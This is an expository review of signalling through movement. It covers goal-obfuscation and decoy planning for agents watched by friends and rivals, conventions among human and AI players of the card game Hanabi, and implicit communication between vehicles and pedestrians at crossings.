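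The method is easiest to understand when every location is one step from every other. The criminal lists the goal and 19 random locations, then visits them in random order. The journey takes about 10 steps on average, and the police have a 5% chance of guessing the goal even if they see the list. No strategy with the same average delay could bring this chance below 4.8%. With 40 locations, the delay doubles to about 20 steps and the chance falls to 2.5%.

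Extra time can't provide this much secrecy when there are few possible goals. The police can always raid the most likely location at the start, so with two equally likely goals, their chance of choosing the right one is at least half. *Anonymous Stochastic Routing*, a 2019 follow-up, shows that an agent's imperfect control over its movements multiplies the delay it needs for a given level of concealment.

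### Friends and rivals with different views

An agent that hides its goal from a rival also loses the help of a friend who is watching. If the two observers see different things, the agent can sometimes inform the friend without informing the rival. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) describes how an agent can plan when observers can't tell some of its actions apart. The agent chooses actions whose visible traces fit at least $k$ goals if the observer is an adversary, or point to its own goal if the observer is a partner. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) combines the two aims in one plan. The method requires the agent to know what each observer can sense and already believes.

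Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply the idea to continuous movement. Each observer $o$ sees only part of the area and has a motive $M_o$ between −1, for a committed rival, and 1, for a committed friend. The legibility $L_o$ of a path is the score used for the robot arm, but calculated only from what this observer sees. Illegibility is the same average with the probability of being wrong in place of the probability of being right, so the two scores add up to 1. The agent looks for the path $\xi$ that maximises

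$$\sum_{M_o \ge 0} M_o\, L_o(\xi) \;+\; \sum_{M_o < 0} |M_o|\,\bigl(1 - L_o(\xi)\bigr).$$

The planner built by Yammanuru and colleagues starts with a straight line to the goal and improves it by trying random changes. The user chooses in advance between two strategies for dealing with rivals. Under the decoy strategy, a path scores higher if it makes a rival believe in a particular wrong goal. Under the avoidance strategy, a path scores lower if it enters a rival's field of view. The researchers regard avoidance as an efficient form of ambiguity, since a rival who sees nothing has no reason to think one goal more likely than another.

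The table gives the legibility scores from the tests. The agent is meant to score high with friends and low with rivals. The observers were all formulas, not people.

| Who is watching | Path | Friend's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one friend | straight | 0.440 | – |
| | planner | 0.452 | – |
| one rival | straight | – | 0.440 |
| | decoy | – | 0.266 |
| | avoidance | – | 0 |
| friend (1) and rival (−1), views partly overlap | straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
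| | decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| one rival, goals in opposite directions | straight | – | 0.676 |
| | decoy | – | 0.234 |
| friend (1), whose view lies inside that of a rival (−0.25) | straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| rival (−1), whose view lies inside that of a friend (0.25) | straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

In the first test, staying in the friend's view meant moving towards the wrong goals, so the planner's path scored only 0.012 higher than the straight line. A path designed to be as legible as possible to someone who could see everything scored 0.333, lower than both, because it bypassed the friend's view.

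In the third test, the agent could signal to the friend while staying out of the rival's sight. It passed through the part of the friend's view that the rival couldn't see, then went around the rival's view. The friend's score was as high as with the decoy strategy.

When the goals lay in opposite directions and the agent couldn't avoid the rival's view, staying in view longer worked better than minimising time in view. Minimising that time would have meant going straight to the goal, which is the most revealing path because no other goal lies that way. With the decoy strategy, the agent headed towards the decoy first. Halfway through the journey, the rival was almost certain that the decoy was the goal, and it only favoured the true goal about three-quarters of the way through.

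Avoidance looks better than it is because Yammanuru and colleagues set the probability of the true goal to 0 for an observer who has seen nothing. Such an observer can still guess, and with three equally likely goals would be right a third of the time, which matches the 0.333 for the path that bypassed the friend. If avoidance also scored 0.333 with rivals, the decoy strategy would mislead a trusting rival more than avoidance in both tests where the researchers compared them.

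The objective also does not account for path length. The longer the planner ran, the more extreme its paths became, much as the robot arm's bulge grew before Dragan and Srinivasa limited how inefficient its motion could be. Yammanuru and colleagues leave open how much time an agent should spend in anyone's view.

### When both see the same stretch

If a friend and a rival see the same part of a path and reason the same way, they reach the same conclusion, so their legibility scores are equal. Since legibility and illegibility add up to 1, the objective reduces to the sum of the two motives times that shared score, plus a constant. With motives of 1 for the friend and −0.25 for the rival, the agent should be as clear as if it had one friend with a motive of 0.75. With 0.25 and −1, it should hide its goal from both. With 1 and −1, every path scores the same.

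No path can therefore satisfy both observers, so their interests have to be traded off. In the last two tests the friend's and rival's views weren't identical, but the planner's path still lowered both their scores. This raised the objective from 0.68 to 0.72 when the rival's motive was stronger, but reduced it from 0.57 to 0.54 when the friend's was stronger. The straight line would have been better in the second case, probably because the planner doesn't maximise the objective directly. It rewards the rival's belief in the decoy, which isn't the same as penalising their belief in the true goal.

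Observers who see the same movement can draw different conclusions if they know different things. Suppose an agent and its friend secretly toss a coin beforehand. The agent turns towards its goal if the coin lands heads and away from it if the coin lands tails. The friend can interpret every turn, but the rival sees left and right turns equally often whatever the goal, and so learns nothing. The agent and its friend must be in contact beforehand, and the method fails if the friend passes the information on. Yammanuru and colleagues leave for later work the case where observers share what they know.

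A friend who sees a decoy meant for someone else may also trust the agent less afterwards. The bottle game suggests this could happen even if the agent breaks no rules, but that game had only 12 players, and the robot was deceiving them rather than someone else.

### A rival who expects to be misled

Most of these planners rely on an observer who takes movement at face value. Masters and Sardina say their observer "does not expect to be deceived", which they consider reasonable for a first encounter. The first round of the repeated study supports this assumption, since exaggeration fooled everybody. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that a rival may learn to recognise a deceptive motion if the agent repeats it. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) still assumes a passive observer. The agent uses an internal model of this observer to estimate the risk of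 revealing its intention, and the paper does not address how the agent could check what a real observer believes.

A decoy is less effective against a suspicious rival when there are fewer possible goals. Suppose the agent always points to a wrong goal, chosen at random, and the rival knows this. With two goals, the rival can identify the true one with certainty. With four, the rival can rule out one and guess correctly a third of the time instead of a quarter. With ten, the rival's chance rises only from 10% to 11%.

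The agent can remove even this advantage by pointing to the true goal as often as to any other. In the cup example, it could visit the cups in random order and stop when it reached the right one. It would travel 5 units when it went straight to A and 11 when it went to B first, for an average of 8. A rival who knew the method would have no better than an even chance of guessing the goal until the hand reached the first cup. The order has to be random because a rival who knew that the agent always visited the wrong cup first could work out which was the right one. The ambiguous route is shorter, at 7 units, but it reveals the goal with 3 units left.

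Ambiguity hides a goal more reliably than a decoy, provided agents with different goals really do behave alike. The route up the middle of the table meets this condition, because a hand reaching for either cup would take it. With four goals, Masters and Sardina's most efficient routes may not meet it, because they head for a point between the true goal and one other. A rival who knew the method could often rule out the remaining two.

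Avoiding a rival's view can similarly reveal an agent's goal. Suppose the rival knows that an agent going to B would normally cross its view, while an agent going to A can easily go around it. If the rival sees nobody, it will suspect A. To hide its goal, the agent has to be equally likely to stay out of sight whichever goal it has.

A rival might also stop expecting efficient behaviour. Savas and colleagues include a parameter for how efficient the observer thinks the agent is. If the observer expects almost random movement, every goal remains equally likely whatever the agent does, so a decoy achieves nothing and the planner takes the shortest route. The rival then can't be deceived, but it can't learn anything from honest movement either, so the agent's goal stays hidden without a detour.

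Tsitsiklis and Xu's result is the firmest of these because it already allows for an observer who knows the agent's strategy. The agent can keep such a rival uncertain by taking longer, but can't give it a false belief. Their observer still has only one guess and no other way to interfere. In *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco instead consider a defender who has to work out which of several targets an attacker is heading for, and who has limited resources to protect them. A defender who waits can be surer of the target but has less time left to protect it, so an attacker may gain from ambiguity even if it only delays the right answer.

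## Moves as messages between teammates in the card game Hanabi

An agent and a friend can agree in advance what a move will mean, as did the pair who used a coin toss to keep a rival from reading their turns. Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, with no rival to hide from. The players share a score, and the difficulty is making themselves understood to each other.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things.

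- A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. It uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- A discard throws a card away and regains a token.
- A play puts a card on its stack. If the card is not the next one in order, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team loses its third life. Under the published rules, the team then scores zero, but many researchers count the cards already on the stacks, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

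Players have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, because they cannot give enough hints to describe every card. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Naming both the colour and the rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50.

### One hint in one position

Bard and colleagues describe a four-player game in which the yellow stack has reached 2, the white stack has reached 1, and the red and blue stacks are empty. Player 0 is about to move. Player 1 holds a red 1, which the team can use, and a yellow 1, which it no longer needs. Player 2's cards include a blue 1 and a red 2.

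Suppose Player 0 points to Player 1's red 1 and says "red". Taken literally, the hint gives Player 1 only the card's colour. If the only red cards Player 1 can see are two in Player 2's hand, and neither is a 1, then eight red cards are unaccounted for, three of which are 1s. The card would be playable with probability 3/8, which is too low to justify risking a life.

But Player 1 can ask why Player 0 spent a token on this card. Player 0 wants the same score, can see the card, and could have told Player 2 about the blue 1 instead. If Player 0 would give this hint nine times as often for a playable card as for an unplayable one, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the card is playable from 3/8 to 27/32, or about 0.84. Player 1 can also ask why the hint named a colour when "1" would have been clearer. A likely answer is that "1" would also have pointed to a card the team can't use, and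 Player 1's yellow 1 is such a card.

None of this requires an agreement. Bard and colleagues note that beginners give and understand such hints in their first game.

Experienced players use a bolder move called a finesse. For example, Player 0 tells Player 2, "You have a 2." The white stack needs a 2, so Player 2 will probably assume the card is the white 2 and play it, but it is the red 2. Player 1, who moves before Player 2, sees the mistake coming and wonders why Player 0 would cause it. The hint makes sense if Player 1 holds the red 1 and can play it before Player 2's turn. If Player 1 plays it, one hint token gets two cards onto the stacks.

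Player 1 may work out by common sense that the red 1 is somewhere in their hand, but not which card it is. With four cards and no other information, they would pick the right one a quarter of the time. Players who use the finesse therefore need a convention about the card's position, such as that it is always the newest. If Player 1 doesn't know the convention, Player 2 plays the red 2 onto an empty stack, and the team loses a life and one of its two red 2s.

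Discards can work the same way. FireFlower, a program that follows human-style conventions, sometimes discards a card that both players know to be playable. Since nobody would waste a useful card, its partner can infer that their own hand contains another copy. A convention about position then lets the partner play that copy without receiving a hint about it.

Other programs use codes that hardly rely on common sense. HatBot, written for five players with four cards each, uses a single hint to give all four teammates a recommendation. Each recommendation is to play or discard one particular card, so there are eight possibilities, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, since HatBot can tell any of four teammates about a colour or a rank. Suppose the recommendations are 3, 6, 1 and 5. They add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives hint number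 7. The teammate whose number is 6 can see everyone else's cards and works out that the others' numbers are 3, 1 and 5. These add up to 9, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 7 minus 1 is 6. The other teammates work out their own numbers in the same way.

WTFWThat, a program that uses a similar code to describe the cards themselves, averages 24.89 points with five players. Anyone who doesn't know the code would take its hints literally and learn very little.

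### How much people read into hints

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far real play goes beyond the literal content of hints. For each card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints. For the red card above, this is 5/8. They compared the average of these probabilities with the actual failure rate.

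In 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, the literal content of the hints implied that 31.4% of plays would fail, but only 5.3% did. Fukushima and colleagues call this difference of about 26 percentage points the convention gap. The name is a little misleading, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a gap, and that preference requires only good sense, not a convention.

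Conventions probably matter most for the 5% of plays in which nobody had pointed to the card. The literal content of the hints implied that 68.5% of these plays would fail, but only 22.3% did. The website's players have a published system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. The records also can't rule out that players learned something from chat or from how long a partner took to move.

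### How learning agents found their own signals

In 2019, Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for artificial agents. They trained agents by self-play, in which one learning program controls every player and adjusts them all to raise the team's score. Their strongest general-purpose learner averaged 22.73 points with two players after 20 billion turns of practice. It did worse with more players, averaging 16.80 with five.

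Signals are hard to learn by trial and error because the meaning of a hint depends on all the situations in which a player would give it. Suppose an agent that has always used the hint "red" for one purpose tries it for another. Its partner still interprets it in the old way, the play goes wrong, and the agent learns to avoid the new use, even if the team would do better with both players switching. When Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player teams separately, about a third got stuck below 15 points.

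Trying things at random also makes an agent harder to understand. Suppose a partner's newest card is playable half the time, and the agent hints "red" if it is playable and "yellow" if it isn't. Each hint conveys 1 bit. If the agent experiments by swapping the colours in one turn out of five, each hint conveys only 0.28 bits, because the partner can't tell the experiments from the normal hints. This gives the partner less reason to rely on the hints and the agent less reason to give them.

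*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) resolved this conflict by having both agents take part in every experiment.

1. Both agents start with the same probabilities for the hidden cards. They calculate these only from what both can see, which makes them a public belief.
2. The agents draw a rule with the help of a random seed that they share. The rule says what the agent whose turn it is will do for every hand its partner might hold.
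3. That agent looks at its partner's hand and follows the rule.
4. Both agents rule out every hand for which the rule would have led to a different action, and update the public belief.

In the example, both agents would know in which turns the colours were swapped, so every hint would convey the full bit. The agents can try out many rules without becoming harder to understand. They also don't have to reason about what each believes the other believes, since both calculate the same public belief.

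A two-player game starts with about 62 trillion possible pairs of hands, too many to check one by one. Foerster and colleagues therefore kept separate probabilities for each card and estimated the updates from a sample of 3,000 hands. Their agents averaged 24.17 points and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games. A similar agent without the public belief update averaged 23.92, so ordinary training accounted for much of the skill.

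The agents had invented their own convention. When one hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card on the next turn more than 80% of the time, whatever colour the card was previously known to be. Sometimes an agent played a card that was bound to fail in order to give its partner information. When the agents took the reasons for past moves into account, they were about 40% less uncertain about the hidden cards than when they used only the literal content of hints and card counting.

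### Good teammates who can't play with strangers

Nothing about red or yellow suggests playing the newest card. As with Lewis's lanterns, another code would have worked equally well, and a separately trained team is likely to find a different one. Bard and colleagues paired agents from ten separate training runs. Each scored at least 20 with its own training partner, but some scored almost nothing with any of the others. Under the researchers' scoring rules, a team that loses all its lives gets zero, so a few misunderstandings were enough to reduce a game's score to zero.

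Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found the same problem with the Simplified Action Decoder, a newer training method. Its agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play, where agents play with partners from separate training runs. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card".

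Strange moves can also confuse an agent that reads too much into them. SmartBot, another hand-written program, assumes that everyone follows its own rules. If a partner doesn't, SmartBot may infer a message the partner didn't intend and conclude that one of its cards can't be any card in the deck. SmartBot crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with a learning agent.

### Other-Play: avoiding arbitrary choices

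Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the levers that give 1. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine. They would do better to choose the lever that gives 0.9, because it is the only one they can both identify.

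Other-Play trains an agent to make this kind of choice. The designer first lists the symmetries $\Phi$ of the game, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best on average when its partner follows the same policy under a random relabelling $\phi$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

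where $J$ is the team's expected score and the superscripts stand for the two players.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so each agent sees a different random recolouring of the cards in every training game. Suppose the agents try to use "red" and "yellow" hints to mean "play your newest card". When one agent hints "red", its partner is equally likely to see any of the five colours, so the partner gets the message only 40% of the time. The code stops being useful and the agents drop it. They can still give special meanings to rank hints, because ranks are not interchangeable: a 1 has to be played before a 2.

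Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its own cards was playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play improved cross-play a lot and barely reduced self-play performance. Card prediction alone helped even more, probably because it encouraged the agents to rely on the literal content of hints.

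The researchers also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so an agent's score with near-copies of itself was a poor guide to how it would do with people. The Other-Play agent was still not an expert partner, since its teams lost all three lives in 45% of games and averaged only slightly more than the 15 or so points of an older program written by hand to play with people.

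Other-Play gives up every signal that depends on telling interchangeable things apart, which is a loss if the partners share a way of doing so. Two people might both choose the first lever because it is first, but Other-Play ignores such labels. Someone also has to list the symmetries, and the method removes only the conventions that those symmetries disturb. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play doesn't remove this rule because recolouring the cards doesn't affect it, but a stranger would find the rule no easier to guess.

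Other-Play can also fail when two conventions tie. If "any colour means play your newest card" and "any colour means play your oldest card" led to equal scores, Other-Play would give no reason to prefer either, and two agents might choose differently. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved this in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They added a tie-breaking rule, which solves the coordination problem as they had defined it. But they concluded that the definition must be wrong, because researchers had been trying to avoid agents that depend on an arbitrary shared rule.

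### Off-Belief Learning: starting from the literal meaning

In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), an agent in training interprets past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made them, regardless of which policy actually did. It still expects future moves to come from the policy it is learning.

At level 1, $\pi_0$ picks moves at random. A random player has no reason for saying "red", so the hint means only that the card is red. In the four-player position, a level-1 agent would leave the probability that the card is playable at about 3/8 and wait for another hint. Its partner accounts for this by giving hints whose literal content is useful.

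At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. A level-1 agent has reasons for its hints, so a hint now also suggests that the card is worth knowing about. Each higher level uses the level below it as $\pi_0$. A sensible beginner reasons similarly when asking why a partner would mention a card. The reasoning starts from the literal meanings of hints instead of an arbitrary code.

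The paper proves that separate training runs with the same $\pi_0$ arrive at the same policy. Using literal meanings alone, the level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points in two-player self-play, about three points below the best agents with conventions.

Fukushima and colleagues later measured how much agents at each level relied on information beyond the literal content. For each level, they ran 1,000 self-play games with one trained agent.

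| Players | Failures implied by literal content | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% |

The higher levels played cards that looked riskier and failed less often, so they recovered much of what level 1 gives up. But this requires partners at compatible levels. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 agent, the cards the level-1 agent played without any hint failed 19.5 percentage points more often than the literal information about them implied. This is probably because a level-5 agent would usually have hinted at a playable card, so its silence was a warning that the level-1 agent ignored.

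The choice of $\pi_0$ and the number of levels are also a kind of convention. Designers can agree on them in a sentence, but a human player has not agreed to either.

### People with artificial partners

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,040 games from a 2017 study in which people played with one of three hand-written programs. Two of them, Full and Intentional, choose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full also treats the person's hints as suggestions to play or discard. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without accounting for how the person will interpret them.

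| Partner | Failures implied by literal content | Actual failures | Hinted cards that were playable | Failures when people played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 57.4% | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 59.3% | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 43.5% | 30.8% |

People took similar risks with all three partners, but the risks were much less successful with Outer, even though Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities for the cards in a person's hand (39%, against about 36% for each of the others). People seem to have assumed that their partner's hints pointed to cards worth playing, which was less often true of Outer's. Two people made over half of the plays, but the differences between Outer and the other partners also appear when the same person's games with different partners are compared.

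When people played with these programs, 84.3% of the plays that nobody had hinted at failed, compared with the 72.2% expected from the literal content of the hints. Pairs of people had done far better than the literal content implied. People playing with the programs may have relied on conventions that the programs didn't share, or missed that a partner's silence was a warning.

People playing with the programs averaged 7.2 points, and pairs of people on hanab.live averaged 18.5, when teams that lost all their lives scored zero. When those teams kept their points, the averages were 12.1 and 20.3. The groups contained different people, so the programs don't account for the whole difference.

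An agent's scores also don't reliably predict whether people will want to play with it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a team's final score was only a weak predictor of how much the person liked the AI, and that the AI's self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. The paper suggests that training should also discourage moves that look irrational to people, even if they work.

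### Language models as partners

Language models were trained on text about Hanabi and can discuss its strategy, so they might have more in common with an unfamiliar teammate than agents that learned only from self-play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. Each model played ten games at each team size, and teams kept their points when they ran out of lives.

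The best language models, including o3, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points when the program running the game listed what each card could still be. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23. R3D2, a specialised agent from *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), scores at least 20 in teams of two to four and about 18 in teams of five. The language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

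Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the game. When the models had to record their own deductions from turn to turn, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok 3 Mini about 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. Training on ratings of possible moves raised the score of a small model with 4 billion parameters by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini.

Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models in one team. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-minis, the average was between the two. This is very different from the Simplified Action Decoder's drop from 23.97 to 2.52. However, the researchers call the evidence preliminary because they tried only one pair of models.

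The mixed team may not have used any conventions, so its result doesn't show that the two models understood each other's. It averaged less than 15 points, while level-1 agents reach 20.92 in the two-player game without conventions. The models did differ in style. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives, while Grok 3 Mini avoided losing any. Such differences could matter more once models play well enough to depend on one another's signals.

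Language models can also learn a convention by reading it, which earlier agents could not do. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gives a model the rules, the current position and a written guide to the conventions of a group of experienced players. Fukushima and colleagues describe the challenge's test partners as agents built from games that people played on hanab.live. A model that follows the guide could, in principle, understand a finesse in its first game with a stranger who follows the same guide.

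## Cars and pedestrians at a crossing

Hanabi players share a score, so each gains when a partner understands a move. A driver and a pedestrian who reach a crossing at the same time share only some interests. Neither wants a collision, but each would rather go first. They usually have a few seconds to settle who does, and they do this mainly through speed, braking and position.

Braking is an implicit signal because it also slows the car, whereas a wave or a flash of the headlights is explicit. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes both kinds of signal and gives the example of pedestrians who claim priority by stepping onto the road.

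### What road users go by

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) covers 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No driver sounded the horn, and only two flashed their headlights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. Vehicles' speed was more informative. At a zebra crossing in Munich, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At a spot in the same city where people jaywalked, none of the 25 vehicles slowed.

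The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. These figures may understate the importance of eye contact, because the observers stopped trying to record it when they found they couldn't be sure when it happened. All six sites had a speed limit of about 50 km/h, and people may gesture more on slower streets, where they are closer together.

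Drivers also rely on one another's movements. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer review a study by Felbel and colleagues (2025) in which motorway drivers described lane changes aloud. Only 13% of the cues they mentioned were explicit, such as indicators, while 42% were movements and the rest concerned the context, such as the spacing of the traffic. In the same collection, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that drivers moved slightly towards a pedestrian when giving way and slightly away when not.

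When a car brakes, a pedestrian has good reason to believe the driver will stop. A driver who isn't going to stop gains nothing by seeming to, because the pedestrian might step out in front of the car. A steady speed is a less convincing sign that the driver won't stop, because a driver who would stop if necessary can also keep going for a while in the hope that the pedestrian will wait.

Some manufacturers have proposed lights or text on the outside of driverless cars to replace the driver's gestures. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that people decided faster when a display showed that the car would yield. But a display can contradict the car's movement. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual-reality study by Lau and colleagues (2024) in which three of 31 people crossed unsafely when a car displayed that it was yielding and then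 didn't, while nobody crossed unsafely when the car had no display.

### Braking early or late

In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) tested how the timing of braking affects pedestrians. Thirty people stood in a simulator that projected a street around them. A car with nobody in it approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting 3 or 6 seconds away. It either braked gently from the beginning, kept its speed for a while and then braked harder, or didn't brake. Each person decided 36 times whether to cross. In a second task, they watched part of an approach and judged whether the car was stopping.

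When the car braked early, people crossed earlier and were better at recognising that it was yielding. They also tended to think that a slow car was yielding even when it wasn't.

When the car was far enough away, a faster car looked less likely to yield in one task, but people were more willing to cross in front of it in the other. A car 6 seconds away is 92 metres off at 55 km/h but only 42 metres off at 25 km/h. With a gap that long, pedestrians may not need to know what the driver intends.

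A pedestrian can detect braking without measuring speed or distance. Suppose the car is $z$ metres away, moving at speed $v$ and braking at rate $b$. The time it would take to arrive at its present speed is $\tau = z/v$, which the eye can estimate from how quickly the car's image grows. This time changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = -1 + \frac{zb}{v^2}.$$

If the car isn't braking, $\tau$ falls by one second every second. To stop before reaching the pedestrian, the car has to brake at a rate of at least $v^2/2z$, and at exactly that rate $\tau$ falls by half a second every second. If $\tau$ falls more slowly than that, the car is braking hard enough to stop.

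In one trial, the car approached at 40 km/h from 67 metres away. When it braked early, it slowed at 0.96 m/s². When it braked late, it kept its speed for 3.4 seconds and then slowed at 2.34 m/s². During those 3.4 seconds, it moved exactly like a car that wasn't going to stop, which is pooling behaviour.

Late braking can also delay the car. Suppose a pedestrian sets off two seconds after the braking starts and takes three seconds to cross. When the pedestrian finishes crossing, a car that braked early is 23 metres away and moving at 23 km/h, so it can speed up again, while a car that braked late has stopped. A driver who has decided to give way therefore saves time by showing this early, provided the pedestrian notices the gentler braking as quickly as harder braking.

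### Planning a movement for its effect on another driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave a driverless car a way to choose such movements for itself. Earlier planners predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. This one accounts for the fact that other drivers will react. It assumes that a driver responds to the car's plan $u_R$ with whatever movement $u_H$ serves the driver best, and picks

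$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\bigr), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H),$$

where $R_R$ and $R_H$ are the rewards of the car and the driver. The researchers estimated the driver's reward from examples of human driving.

With this method, the car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these movements as signals, and the model of the driver includes no beliefs that a signal could change. The driver in the model goes ahead because the junction is clearer. A real driver may also understand the movement as an invitation to go.

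Small movements may go unnoticed, though. In another study that Lee and Domeyer review, Mohammad and colleagues (2024) had a simulated car slow down briefly to show its intention to a driver who was thinking of overtaking. This didn't affect whether drivers overtook or how quickly they decided, perhaps because they couldn't see such slight braking in the simulator.

### When it hurts to be known for yielding

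Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing now, loses 100 in a collision and gets 0 by waiting. If the car yields with probability $q$, and hits anyone it doesn't yield to, stepping out is worth $q - 100(1-q)$. This is positive only if $q$ is above 100/101, or about 99%.

If 90% of drivers would brake for someone who stepped out, stepping out is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the pedestrian waits for everyone. Even the drivers who would have braked get past without delay, because the pedestrian can't tell them from the rest. Suppose that driverless cars always brake and are easy to recognise. Their appearance shows that they will brake, so the pedestrian steps out and delays them, but still waits for the other cars.

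Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that driverless cars would avoid risk, which would let pedestrians cross in front of them with impunity. This might encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but slower journeys through cities might also put people off driverless cars.

Pedestrians could hold up such a car indefinitely if they kept arriving. How long it waits in practice depends on how busy the crossing is. If pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, and each one steps out at once and blocks the road for $T$ seconds, the average delay is

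$$\frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1 - \lambda T}{\lambda}.$$

The table gives the delay when each pedestrian blocks the road for 5 seconds.

| A pedestrian arrives on average every | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1 second | 142 seconds |

Exploitation would hardly matter on a quiet street, but it could bring traffic near a busy station almost to a standstill.

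A car's behaviour can show a pedestrian that it is stopping now, and also that it would stop for anyone who stepped out. Once a car has begun to yield, it benefits if the pedestrian knows it is stopping, because they cross sooner, but it loses if people know it would stop for anyone. Repeatedly showing that it is stopping gradually reveals that it would stop for anyone, just as the informed player in the repeated game gave away her secret by using it. Someone who considers every yielding rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and then sees 100 driverless cars yield without exception, would put the chance that the next one yields at 101/102, which is enough to make stepping out worthwhile.

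### Whether people take advantage

Lee and Domeyer review several experiments in which people met a car that seemed to be driverless. In a study by Harkin and colleagues (2025), a hidden driver drove such a car through a junction with traffic lights. Pedestrians and cyclists set off sooner in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, which might mean they were exploiting its readiness to yield. But they also turned to look at it more often, and only 18.7% identified it as driverless, so the rest can't have been relying on a driverless car to yield.

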